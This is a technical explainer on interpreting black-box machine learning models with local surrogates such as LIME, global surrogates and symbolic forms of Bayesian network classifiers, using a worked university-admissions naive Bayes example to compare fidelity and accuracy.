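# Explaining a trained model with a local surrogate, a global surrogate or a symbolic form of a Bayesian network

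## Black boxes, explanations after the fact, and three kinds of stand-in

A machine learning model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. A bank's model might take a borrower's income and payment history and return "will default" or "will not default". Each item in the description is a feature, a full set of feature values is an instance, and the right answer for an instance is its label. Training adjusts the model on instances with known labels until its predictions match those labels well.

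People can read some trained models directly. A decision tree, for example, is a flow chart of tests on features. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) shows one for mortgage lending that predicts that a borrower with a credit score above 748 will not default. Other models are far too large to read this way. A single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications (*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretability), and no human can follow them from input to output.

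One response is to keep using the large model for predictions and build a second, simpler object to explain them. That object can be a simple model that imitates the large one, either around a single prediction or everywhere. It can also be a symbolic form of a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables with probabilities attached.

### Basic terms

A black box is a model that people can query for outputs but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates the two cases. A deep neural network is usually too complicated to understand, even for someone who can see all its parameters. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, is a black box because it is proprietary. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond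 Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that a model can also be opaque to its end users, or to experts in the field where they apply it, without being opaque to its developers.

In this literature, an explanation of a black box describes how the model works, not the world it makes predictions about. If a lender's model gives people lower scores for owning an old phone, a good explanation mentions the phone, whether or not owning one has anything to do with repayment.

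A post hoc explanation explains a model after training, without changing it. Permutation feature importance, a standard example, shuffles the values of one feature across the data set and measures how much the model's error rises. The alternative is to train a readable model in the first place, such as a small decision tree.

A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any type of model. The shuffling method is model-agnostic. Finding out which kinds of image make a particular neuron respond is post hoc, meaning that it happens after training, but it isn't model-agnostic because it requires a model with neurons. The two properties are easy to confuse. In *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020) at one point treat post hoc explanations as model-agnostic simply because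 they come after training, but later mention post hoc methods that are specific to one type of model. The difference matters for Bayesian networks because one of the main techniques is post hoc but needs access to the model's internals.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, for example why the bank's model expects this borrower to default. A global explanation concerns the model in general, for example how credit score affects its predictions across all borrowers.

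Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, describe two basic ways to explain a black box, which can also be combined. One is to change the inputs and observe how the outputs change, and the other is to train a readable model on the black box's predictions. The readable model is a surrogate, meaning a simple model that learns to reproduce another model's outputs rather than the true labels. For example, a decision tree is a surrogate if it learns from a neural network's loan decisions, but not if it learns from records of who repaid.

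Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, put the definition as an optimisation problem:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} S(w(x), b(x))$$

Here $b$ is the black box, $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of models simple enough to read (such as decision trees of depth three), $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of inputs, and $S$ is a penalty for disagreement. The surrogate $w^*$ is the readable model with the lowest average penalty. Ordinary training has the same form, with the true label $y$ in place of $b(x)$. Because the formula doesn't use the true labels, a surrogate that fits well also copies the black box's mistakes. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match those of the black box.

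The vocabulary is not settled. Afroogh and colleagues use "proxy" as a synonym for "surrogate" and "faithfulness" for what others call "fidelity", and they complain that researchers disagree on whether "explainability" and "interpretability" mean the same thing.

### Local and global surrogates

Local and global surrogates differ in $\mathcal{X}$, the set of inputs on which the surrogate has to agree with the black box.

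For a local surrogate, those inputs all lie near one instance, and the aim is to explain one prediction. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on a tool for reasoning over decision-tree explanations, describes the procedure. The user chooses an instance, generates a neighbourhood of artificial inputs around it, has the black box label each of them, and trains a tree on the result. The resulting explanations are valid only for that instance. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which usually fits a linear model instead of a tree and gives nearby points more weight. When Islam and colleagues applied LIME to their mortgage data, the black box gave one customer a default probability of 1 and the local surrogate gave 0.99, with a list of how much each feature contributed. Local surrogates are useful because a model that is very complicated as a whole can still behave simply in a small region, though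 the surrogate may be badly wrong elsewhere.

A global surrogate has to agree with the black box over the whole input distribution, so $\mathcal{X}$ is normally the training data or a large sample that resembles it. One runs the training data through the black box and fits a simple model to its outputs instead of the original labels. Islam and colleagues did this with a random forest, a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees, and obtained a single tree that approximates the forest. A single tree gives an overview that no collection of local explanations gives directly. But Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that a surrogate can be simple and also match a complicated model everywhere. They think global explanations tend to be either unreadable or too simplistic to represent the original.

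### Bayesian networks and the third family

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles, with a probability table at each node, and the graph and tables together define a joint distribution. That is, they assign a probability to every combination of values of the variables. Each node stands for one variable, and the nodes with arrows into it are its parents. The table at a node lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of the parents' values. To get the probability of a complete combination, one multiplies the matching entry from each table:

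$$\Pr(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(X_i \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X_i))$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$ stands for the parents of $X_i$. This can save a great deal of space. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, but if no variable has more than three parents, the network's tables need at most 80 probabilities.

In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Chan and Darwiche (2003) use a four-node example network with an arrow from pregnancy to each of three tests for it. In their tables, the urine test comes out negative for 27% of pregnant patients and positive for 10.7% of those who are not pregnant.

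Such a network becomes a Bayesian network classifier once someone picks one variable as the class and sets a threshold. It labels an instance by the probability of the class variable given the features. Chan and Darwiche set the threshold at 0.9, so a patient is classified as pregnant if the probability of pregnancy given the test results is 0.9 or more. With more than two classes, the classifier picks the most probable one. The classifier's decision function maps feature values to the final label, without the probabilities.

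The pregnancy network is also an example of naive Bayes, the simplest Bayesian network classifier, in which the class has an arrow to every feature and there are no other arrows. This structure makes the features independent of one another given the class. The probability of class $c$ is then proportional to a plain product:

$$\Pr(c \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto \Pr(c) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid c)$$

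The word "naive" refers to the independence assumption, which Burkart and Huber say rarely holds in reality but makes the problem much simpler. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In Chan and Darwiche's version, each feature value adds a fixed amount, its weight of evidence, to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(c \mid \mathbf{x})}{\Pr(\bar{c} \mid \mathbf{x})} = \log \frac{\Pr(c)}{\Pr(\bar{c})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\Pr(x_i \mid c)}{\Pr(x_i \mid \bar{c})}$$

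where $\bar{c}$ is the other class.

The third family of explanations, called "symbolic Bayesian network transformation", covers two procedures that share little beyond the Bayesian network.

One is exact compilation, which converts the decision function of a Bayesian network classifier into a logical form that people can query efficiently. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) sets out the idea. Any classifier with discrete features maps each combination of feature values to a yes or a no, even if it uses probabilities to get there, so a logical formula can express the same map without them. In a small example from *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026), an instance belongs to the class exactly when feature E is false or features D and F are both true. Compilation works from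 the network's graph and tables, so it is not strictly model-agnostic. Zhang and Darwiche note that methods that only query the model can scale better, but their explanations are approximate and come without hard guarantees.

The other procedure is model-agnostic and approximates the black box with a learned network. Moreira and colleagues take one prediction of a black box, generate variations on its input, and learn a Bayesian network that approximates the black box for that prediction. The network shows which features are associated with the prediction and how the features depend on one another, while a list of feature weights does not show the dependencies. This makes the procedure a local surrogate whose simple model is a Bayesian network, and the network is not guaranteed to match the black box.

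In compilation, the Bayesian network is the model to explain and the logical form is the explanation, whereas in approximation the network itself is the explanation.

### A running example: university admissions

Shih and colleagues illustrate their method with a naive Bayes classifier that decides whether to admit a student to a university. The classifier is small enough to check by hand, with a class variable, "admit", and four yes/no features. Each feature has a false positive rate, the probability that an applicant in the "reject" class has it, and a false negative rate, the probability that an applicant in the "admit" class lacks it.

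| Feature | Positive (+) means | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | has work experience | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| F | is a first-time applicant | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| E | passed the entrance exam | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| G | has the expected grades | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The prior probability of "admit", before anyone looks at the features, is 0.30. The classifier admits an applicant if the probability of "admit" given the four features is at least the threshold of 0.50. These nine rates and probabilities and the threshold specify the classifier completely. Without independence assumptions, a joint distribution over five yes/no variables would need 31 separate probabilities.

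The independence assumption applies to work experience and grades only within each class. Across all applicants, the two are correlated because both are common in the "admit" class and rare in the other. Among all applicants, 37% have the expected grades, compared with 80% of those with work experience.

Take an applicant who is positive on all four features. The probability that an "admit" applicant has work experience is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and the other three false negative rates convert in the same way. Multiplying by the prior gives, for "admit",

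$$0.30 \times 0.96 \times 0.70 \times 0.40 \times 0.97 = 0.0782208$$

and for "reject", using the false positive rates as they stand,

$$0.70 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.15 \times 0.11 = 0.000231$$

The posterior, meaning the probability of "admit" after taking the features into account, is the "admit" product as a share of the total:

$$\frac{0.0782208}{0.0782208 + 0.000231} = 0.9971$$

That is well above 0.50, so the classifier admits the applicant. The same arithmetic for the other 15 combinations completes the table.

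| W | F | E | G | Probability of "admit" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 0.0002 | reject |
| − | − | − | + | 0.0426 | reject |
| − | − | + | − | 0.0006 | reject |
| − | − | + | + | 0.1438 | reject |
| − | + | − | − | 0.0016 | reject |
| − | + | − | + | 0.2933 | reject |
| − | + | + | − | 0.0060 | reject |
| − | + | + | + | 0.6105 | admit |
| + | − | − | − | 0.0354 | reject |
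| + | − | − | + | 0.9057 | admit |
| + | − | + | − | 0.1218 | reject |
| + | − | + | + | 0.9732 | admit |
| + | + | − | − | 0.2552 | reject |
| + | + | − | + | 0.9890 | admit |
| + | + | + | − | 0.5642 | admit |
| + | + | + | + | 0.9971 | admit |

Six of the 16 combinations lead to admission, but the combinations are not equally common. An applicant has four positives with probability about 0.078, the total calculated above, and four negatives with probability 0.38. Anyone fitting a global surrogate to this classifier must therefore decide whether to count every combination once or weight each by how often it occurs.

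The last column is the decision function. It gives the same output for applicants with posteriors of 0.5642 and 0.9971. It would not change if the university moved the threshold to 0.30 or 0.56, because no posterior lies between 0.2933 and 0.5642.

All of this classifier's numbers are visible, so it is not a black box. Anyone can still treat it as one by hiding the rates and allowing only queries, and then compare a surrogate's explanation with the full table.

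## Predictive accuracy, fidelity and what separation preserves

### The argument for separation

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that using only readable models for prediction is often a severe restriction. They would rather let developers pick whatever model predicts best and explain it with a separate tool.

One argument for separating the explanation from the model is that developers can then use a deep neural network for tasks that a short rule list or a small decision tree can't do accurately. Deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative is one such task. The vocabulary alone is too large for these simpler models, and words also interact, as in "not bad". Images and audio raise the same difficulty.

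Separation also leaves the form of the explanation open. A person trained in statistics may be able to read a Bayesian network, while most people find a linear model easier. Tolerance for detail also varies. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. The developer of a readable model has to choose the form and level of detail before training it. With separate explanations, the same model can have a three-line explanation for a customer and a long one for an auditor.

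The explanation can even use features that the model doesn't. Many text models convert words into embeddings, long lists of numbers that readers can't interpret, so even a linear model of embeddings is unreadable. A separate explanation can refer to the words themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrate this on the sentence "This is not bad." with two classifiers, a logistic regression on individual words and a neural network on sentence embeddings. They explain both with the same kind of chart, showing a weight for each word. This makes the two models easy to compare, and users don't have to learn a new format if the developer switches models.

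In the chart for the neural network, "not" and "bad" both have positive weights, although only the combination makes the sentence positive, and a list of word weights cannot show this. Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that some legal or ethical settings may require exact explanations, and that a readable model is preferable where it is just as accurate as a black box.

### Three measures

Let $f$ be the black box, $g$ the surrogate, $X$ an instance drawn from some distribution, and $Y$ its true label. For class labels, there are three numbers to keep apart:

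$$\mathrm{acc}(f) = \Pr(f(X) = Y), \qquad \mathrm{fid} = \Pr(g(X) = f(X)), \qquad \mathrm{acc}(g) = \Pr(g(X) = Y)$$

These are the black box's predictive accuracy, the surrogate's fidelity to the black box, and the surrogate's own accuracy on the true labels.

If the surrogate is used only to explain the black box, the black box still makes every prediction, so $\mathrm{acc}(f)$ stays the same however bad the surrogate is. A poor surrogate can mislead its readers, but it doesn't change who gets a loan. Simplifying the surrogate can lower its fidelity to the black box. The surrogate's own accuracy matters when someone uses it to make predictions or to draw conclusions about the world.

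People confuse fidelity with accuracy. The survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) lists them as separate criteria, but later describes comparing the accuracies of the two models as the usual way to check a simplified one. That comparison can't establish fidelity. If two models are each right 90% of the time but never make a mistake on the same case, they disagree on 20% of all cases.

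For numerical outputs, a common fidelity score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X) - g(X))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box perfectly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the black box's average output. With $Y$ in place of $f(X)$, the same formula measures predictive accuracy.

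### What happens if the surrogate replaces the model

Suppose that someone likes the surrogate enough to discard the black box and predict with the surrogate instead. Fidelity then limits how much accuracy can change. Cases that both models get right count equally towards both accuracies and cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{acc}(f) - \mathrm{acc}(g) = \Pr(f \text{ right}, g \text{ wrong}) - \Pr(f \text{ wrong}, g \text{ right})$$

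Both events on the right-hand side require the models to disagree, and they can't happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most $1 - \mathrm{fid}$. Therefore

$$|\mathrm{acc}(f) - \mathrm{acc}(g)| \le 1 - \mathrm{fid}$$

as long as all three numbers refer to the same distribution. A surrogate with 95% fidelity is at most 5 percentage points less accurate than the black box. It could also be up to 5 points more accurate, if it happens to smooth over the black box's mistakes.

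The university admissions classifier of Shih and colleagues is small enough that we can compute a surrogate's fidelity exactly. The surrogate "admit if the applicant has work experience (W) and the expected grades (G)" ignores first-time status (F) and the entrance exam (E). It agrees with the classifier on 14 of the 16 feature combinations, or 87.5%. The two exceptions are applicants who have everything except work experience and applicants who have everything except the grades, whom the classifier admits and the surrogate rejects.

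Applicants with those two combinations are rare, however. From the rates in the classifier's specification, their probabilities are

$$\Pr(-+++) = 0.00326 + 0.00208 = 0.00534$$

$$\Pr(+++-) = 0.00242 + 0.00187 = 0.00429$$

where the signs give the features in the order W, F, E, G, and each sum adds the "admit" part to the "reject" part. Together they make up 0.96% of applicants, so on applicants drawn from the network's own distribution the rule has a fidelity of 99.04%.

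The rule's accuracy is the probability that an "admit" applicant has both features, plus the probability that a "reject" applicant lacks at least one:

$$0.30 \times 0.96 \times 0.97 + 0.70 \times (1 - 0.10 \times 0.11) = 0.27936 + 0.69230 = 0.97166$$

The classifier is slightly more accurate than the rule because it admits the two disputed groups, in which "admit" applicants are the majority. This adds 0.118 percentage points of accuracy in one group and 0.055 in the other. Replacing the classifier with the rule would therefore cut accuracy from 97.34% to 97.17%, a loss of 0.17 percentage points, well below the upper bound of 0.96. The loss is so small because the classifier is right about only 59% of the disputed applicants.

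The rule's fidelity depends heavily on which applicants one counts.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Rule agrees with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 16 combinations counted once | – | 87.5% |
| Everyone, weighted by frequency | 100% | 99.04% |
| First-time applicants who passed the exam | 10.5% | 90.8% |
| Everyone else | 89.5% | 100% |

All the disagreements fall among first-time applicants who passed the exam. A university that recruited mainly from this group would see far more errors than you would expect from the 99% figure, even if the rule and the classifier stayed the same. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore treats fidelity as a property of a surrogate on a chosen "use set" of inputs, and recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable.

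It also helps to compare a surrogate's fidelity with a baseline. A rule that rejects everyone agrees with this classifier on 70.3% of applicants, so a surrogate with 75% fidelity would have captured very little of the classifier's behavior.

The bound above applies to class labels, and fidelity measured by $R^2$ gives a weaker guarantee of the surrogate's accuracy. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to it. The network's $R^2$ on the true costs was 0.87, and the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. But the surrogate's $R^2$ on the true costs was 0.67, below the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data.

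A drop of that size is compatible with high fidelity. The surrogate's root-mean-square error can be as large as the network's plus the root-mean-square difference between the two models' outputs. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the true costs, an $R^2$ of 0.87 and a fidelity of 0.92 guarantee an $R^2$ of only about 0.59 for the surrogate. Still, the result looks odd next to the ordinary linear model. If all the scores came from a single population, least-squares algebra would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network should already include such a simple correction, so part of the accuracy gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted the models or split the data.

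Eshbaugh also tested the effect of a distribution shift. The network and its linear surrogate were trained on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income range, then evaluated on the lowest and highest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the high-income tail, but about 0.29 in the low-income tail. The surrogate predicted house prices clearly worse than the network in the middle, but better in the high-income tail. So even a stable fidelity score doesn't show which of the two models to trust on new data.

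### Rudin's objection

Rudin thinks it is a mistake to explain a black box with a second model when the decisions are high-stakes. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would be the same function and could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. With 90% agreement, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and a reader can't tell which ones.

Agreement on the output isn't enough either, because the surrogate may use different features from the original model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries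 of predictions" instead of explanations.

The admissions rule has a milder form of this problem. The rule and the classifier both admit an applicant with all four features. Without work experience, the rule would reject this applicant, but the classifier would still admit them, with a probability of 0.61.

The argument that perfect agreement makes the black box redundant applies best to global surrogates. A local surrogate could match the black box perfectly around one borrower and still be useless for predictions about anyone else. Perfect agreement also doesn't guarantee readability. A logical form compiled from a Bayesian network classifier always gives the same decisions as the classifier, but it can be too large to read and still be useful for answering queries.

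Some of the wrong explanations are easy to catch. The black box is still available, so one can compare its output with the explanation model's for each case and withhold the explanation when they differ. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest showing explanations only where they are accurate. For the admissions rule, this would leave about 1% of applicants without an explanation. It would not catch the error for the applicant with all four features, because the outputs match and only the implied reasons are wrong. I think Rudin's objection that we can't know which explanations are wrong is strongest for errors of this kind.

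### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin also argues that a black box is often unnecessary, because complex and simple classifiers usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. COMPAS is no more accurate than a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors helped much more than changing the algorithm.

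Some broader comparisons reached similar conclusions. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalised additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability. A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so people can inspect each feature's effect on a graph.

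Predictive accuracy can depend heavily on which readable model one picks. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a black box that combines many trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a single decision tree reached 0.932. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for classification, so there is no reliable default. They also found that methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train.

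Black boxes have improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are pretrained on a huge number of mostly synthetic tables, and can then use the labelled examples in a new table to make predictions without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared one of these models, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of classification data sets. The table shows mean accuracy in percent. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalised additive model, and CatBoost is a black box that combines many trees.

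| Collection | Data sets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against CatBoost, since the EBM is within a point of it on three collections and two points behind on TALENT. The EBM trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and logistic regression is far behind both. Eisenberg and colleagues capped the training data at 1,600 rows, so these figures are weak evidence about large data sets.

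A leaderboard without that cap shows a wider spread. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rates 99 methods on 51 data sets using the Elo system from chess, in which methods gain points by beating each other. The best EBM entry has 1,254 points, ahead of the best random forest at 1,173 but behind CatBoost at 1,400. The top foundation model has 1,957. Elo ratings count wins and ignore their size, so this gap could consist of many small differences in accuracy. Even so, insisting on a readable model for tabular data now brings a measurable disadvantage in predictive performance, and a larger one than when tree ensembles were the main competition.

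Eisenberg and colleagues also try to avoid losing accuracy. Their method uses the foundation model to fit a new linear rule for each case, and that rule makes the prediction. The method trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average. The weights show exactly how the rule reached its score, but not why the foundation model led to that rule.

Another compromise is to use a readable model for some cases and a black box for the rest. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrid models that learn a set of rules together with the region where they apply. A hybrid model's transparency is the share of cases that its rules handle. In the admissions example, the two-feature rule could handle every case except first-time applicants who passed the exam. This hybrid would have a transparency of 89.5% and make the same decisions as the original classifier.

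### Training the model and its surrogate together

Researchers normally fit a surrogate to a black box that is already trained. Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, instead train the black box to be easy for a surrogate to imitate. This gives up the separation that Ribeiro and colleagues defend, because the choice of explanation now affects the predictions.

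Their black box is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and the surrogate is a linear model with parameters $\phi$. The network has two quantities to minimise, its prediction error $L_{\text{pred}}$ and its mean squared disagreement with the surrogate, $L_{\text{PF}}$. Each training step first adjusts the surrogate to fit the current network. The algorithm then computes how the network's parameters should change to reduce each quantity, and combines the two directions:

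$$d = \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pred}} + (1 - \alpha) \nabla_\theta L_{\text{PF}}$$

It picks the $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that makes $d$ as short as possible. If $d$ is zero, training has reached a point where the two goals conflict. Otherwise, a small enough step against $d$ reduces both quantities.

Charalampakos and colleagues compared this with the usual procedure of training the network first and fitting the surrogate afterwards. Lower is better in the disagreement columns. The prediction score is F1 for ADULT and MAGIC (higher is better) and mean squared error for POWER and HOUSING (lower is better).

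| Data set | Network's prediction score, separate | Network's prediction score, joint | Disagreement, separate | Disagreement, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT (F1) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.000012 |
| MAGIC (F1) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |
| POWER (error) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |
| HOUSING (error) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.014 |

Disagreement fell by more than 99% on ADULT and MAGIC and by about 95% on the other two. The F1 score on MAGIC fell by 4 points and the error on HOUSING rose by about a sixth, although Charalampakos and colleagues reported a loss of less than 3 percentage points of accuracy in their abstract. When they used LIME's local surrogates to explain individual predictions on ADULT, the average disagreement near each instance also fell, from 0.16 to 0.038.

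The improvement comes from changing the network. When Charalampakos and colleagues trained both models at the same time, but with the network minimizing only its prediction error, disagreement on HOUSING stayed at 0.31. They also trained a copy of the accurate network to stay close to the original while becoming easier to imitate. They judge this method inferior to joint training, but their figures support that only for fidelity. The copy's prediction scores match those of the separately trained network on all four data sets, and disagreement still fell to 0.01 on ADULT and 0.08 on HOUSING.

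On MAGIC, a mean squared disagreement of 0.00003 means that the predictions of the jointly trained network and its linear surrogate typically differ by about 0.005. The surrogate could therefore probably replace the network with almost no change in decisions, which is the situation Rudin describes. A linear model trained directly on the MAGIC labels scored 0.78, against 0.82 for the jointly trained network, so the surrogate may be more accurate than the directly trained linear model. Charalampakos and colleagues' results tables don't include the surrogate's accuracy on the true labels, which is needed to confirm this.

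## Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is the best-known local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people decide whether to trust a model's predictions. Many later methods keep its structure and replace one part.

### How LIME works

LIME first describes the instance in a form that a person can read. Let $x$ be the instance as the black box receives it, such as a grid of pixel values, and let $x'$ be a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each component of the instance. The components of a text are its words, and those of an image are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. An entry is 1 if its component is present and 0 if it is missing, so the list for the original instance is all ones.

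Tables are harder because a credit score can't be missing in the way a word can. *LIMETREE* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to cut each numerical column into bins. An entry is 1 if the value is in the same bin as the original value and 0 otherwise. For a borrower in the bin "above 748", a 0 could mean a score of 740 or 500, and the black box may make very different predictions for those two scores.

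LIME next makes altered copies of the input. For each copy, it randomly picks how many components to keep, and then which ones. This gives a list $z'$, which LIME converts back into an input $z$ for the black box. It deletes the dropped words from a text, or paints the dropped superpixels of an image grey. The black box then returns $f(z)$, usually the probability of one class. If there are several classes, LIME explains each one separately.

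Each copy gets a weight that depends on its distance from the original:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance, such as cosine distance for text or Euclidean distance for images. The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how fast the weight falls as distance grows. A copy identical to the original has weight 1, and a copy at distance $\sigma$ has weight 0.37. The explanation can change a lot with the choice of $\sigma$.

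Finally, LIME fits the surrogate $g$, a linear model with one weight per component, $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$. Its loss is the weighted squared disagreement with the black box over the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of altered copies:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the model that minimises this loss plus a penalty for complexity:

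$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$G$ is the set of candidate surrogates, here all linear models, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how hard $g$ is to read. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to zero for models with at most $K$ non-zero weights and to infinity for all others, so $K$ limits the length of the explanation.

Finding the best $K$ components exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses $K$ components approximately, using the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. It then refits their weights by least squares.

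The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of copies and the speed of the black box, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took less than 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a Google image classifier, took about 10 minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two ways LIME can fail. First, the components may be unable to express what the model does. For example, no list of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, the black box may be far from linear even near the instance. Measuring the surrogate's fidelity on the altered copies can detect this second failure, and they suggest showing the user the result.

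### A local fit for one applicant

The university admissions classifier shows what such a fit gets right and wrong. The earlier applicant has work experience (W), is applying for the first time (F), passed the entrance exam (E) and has the expected grades (G). The classifier gives this applicant a 0.997 probability of "admit". The four features are already readable, and a "missing" feature is one whose value is negative. They have only 16 combinations, so we can query the classifier on all of them instead of sampling.

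The simplest approach is to flip one feature at a time. The probability falls by 0.387 without W, 0.024 without F, 0.008 without E and 0.433 without G. A linear surrogate built from these drops starts at 0.997 and subtracts the drop for each missing feature. For an applicant who lacks both W and F, it predicts 0.587, an admission, but the true value is 0.144, a rejection.

The surrogate fails because the features interact on the probability scale. An applicant with the other three features is almost certain of admission, so losing F lowers the probability of admission by only 0.024, compared with 0.467 for an applicant without W. The single-flip surrogate gets the decision wrong for six of the 16 feature combinations.

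LIME would also use combinations with several missing features. Suppose the weight of a combination halves with each missing feature. This is the exponential kernel with $D^2$ equal to the number of missing features and $\sigma \approx 1.20$. A weighted least-squares fit to all 16 combinations then gives feature weights of 0.516 for W, 0.189 for F, 0.119 for E and 0.551 for G.

| Missing features | Classifier | Single-flip surrogate | Weighted surrogate |
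|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1.053 |
| W | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.536 |
| G | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| W and F | 0.144 | 0.587 | 0.347 |
| E and G | 0.255 | 0.556 | 0.382 |
| F and E | 0.906 | 0.965 | 0.744 |
| all four | 0.0002 | 0.146 | −0.323 |

The weighted surrogate makes the right decision for all 16 combinations and accounts for 91% of the weighted variance in the classifier's outputs. But it gives the applicant being explained a probability of 1.053, and *LIMETREE* warns that such values can confuse readers. The weight of F is also eight times as large as in the single-flip surrogate, although both surrogates describe the same applicant and classifier.

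A limit of $K = 2$ would keep W and G with the same weights and drop the rest. That surrogate admits exactly the applicants who have both features, so around this applicant LIME produces the two-feature rule from the discussion of fidelity. The surrogate explains 83% of the weighted variance.

All of these errors disappear if the surrogate predicts the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability. A naive Bayes classifier adds up one weight of evidence per feature on that scale, so it is already a linear model. The applicant with all four features has log-odds of 5.825. Losing W always costs 5.375, losing F 2.234, losing E 1.329 and losing G 5.567. Without W and F, the result is

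$$5.825 - 5.375 - 2.234 = -1.784$$

which converts back to a probability of 0.144, the correct value. The other 15 combinations come out right as well, and the kernel width no longer matters, because a linear model that fits every point perfectly is the best fit under any weights. The local surrogate has become an exact global one.

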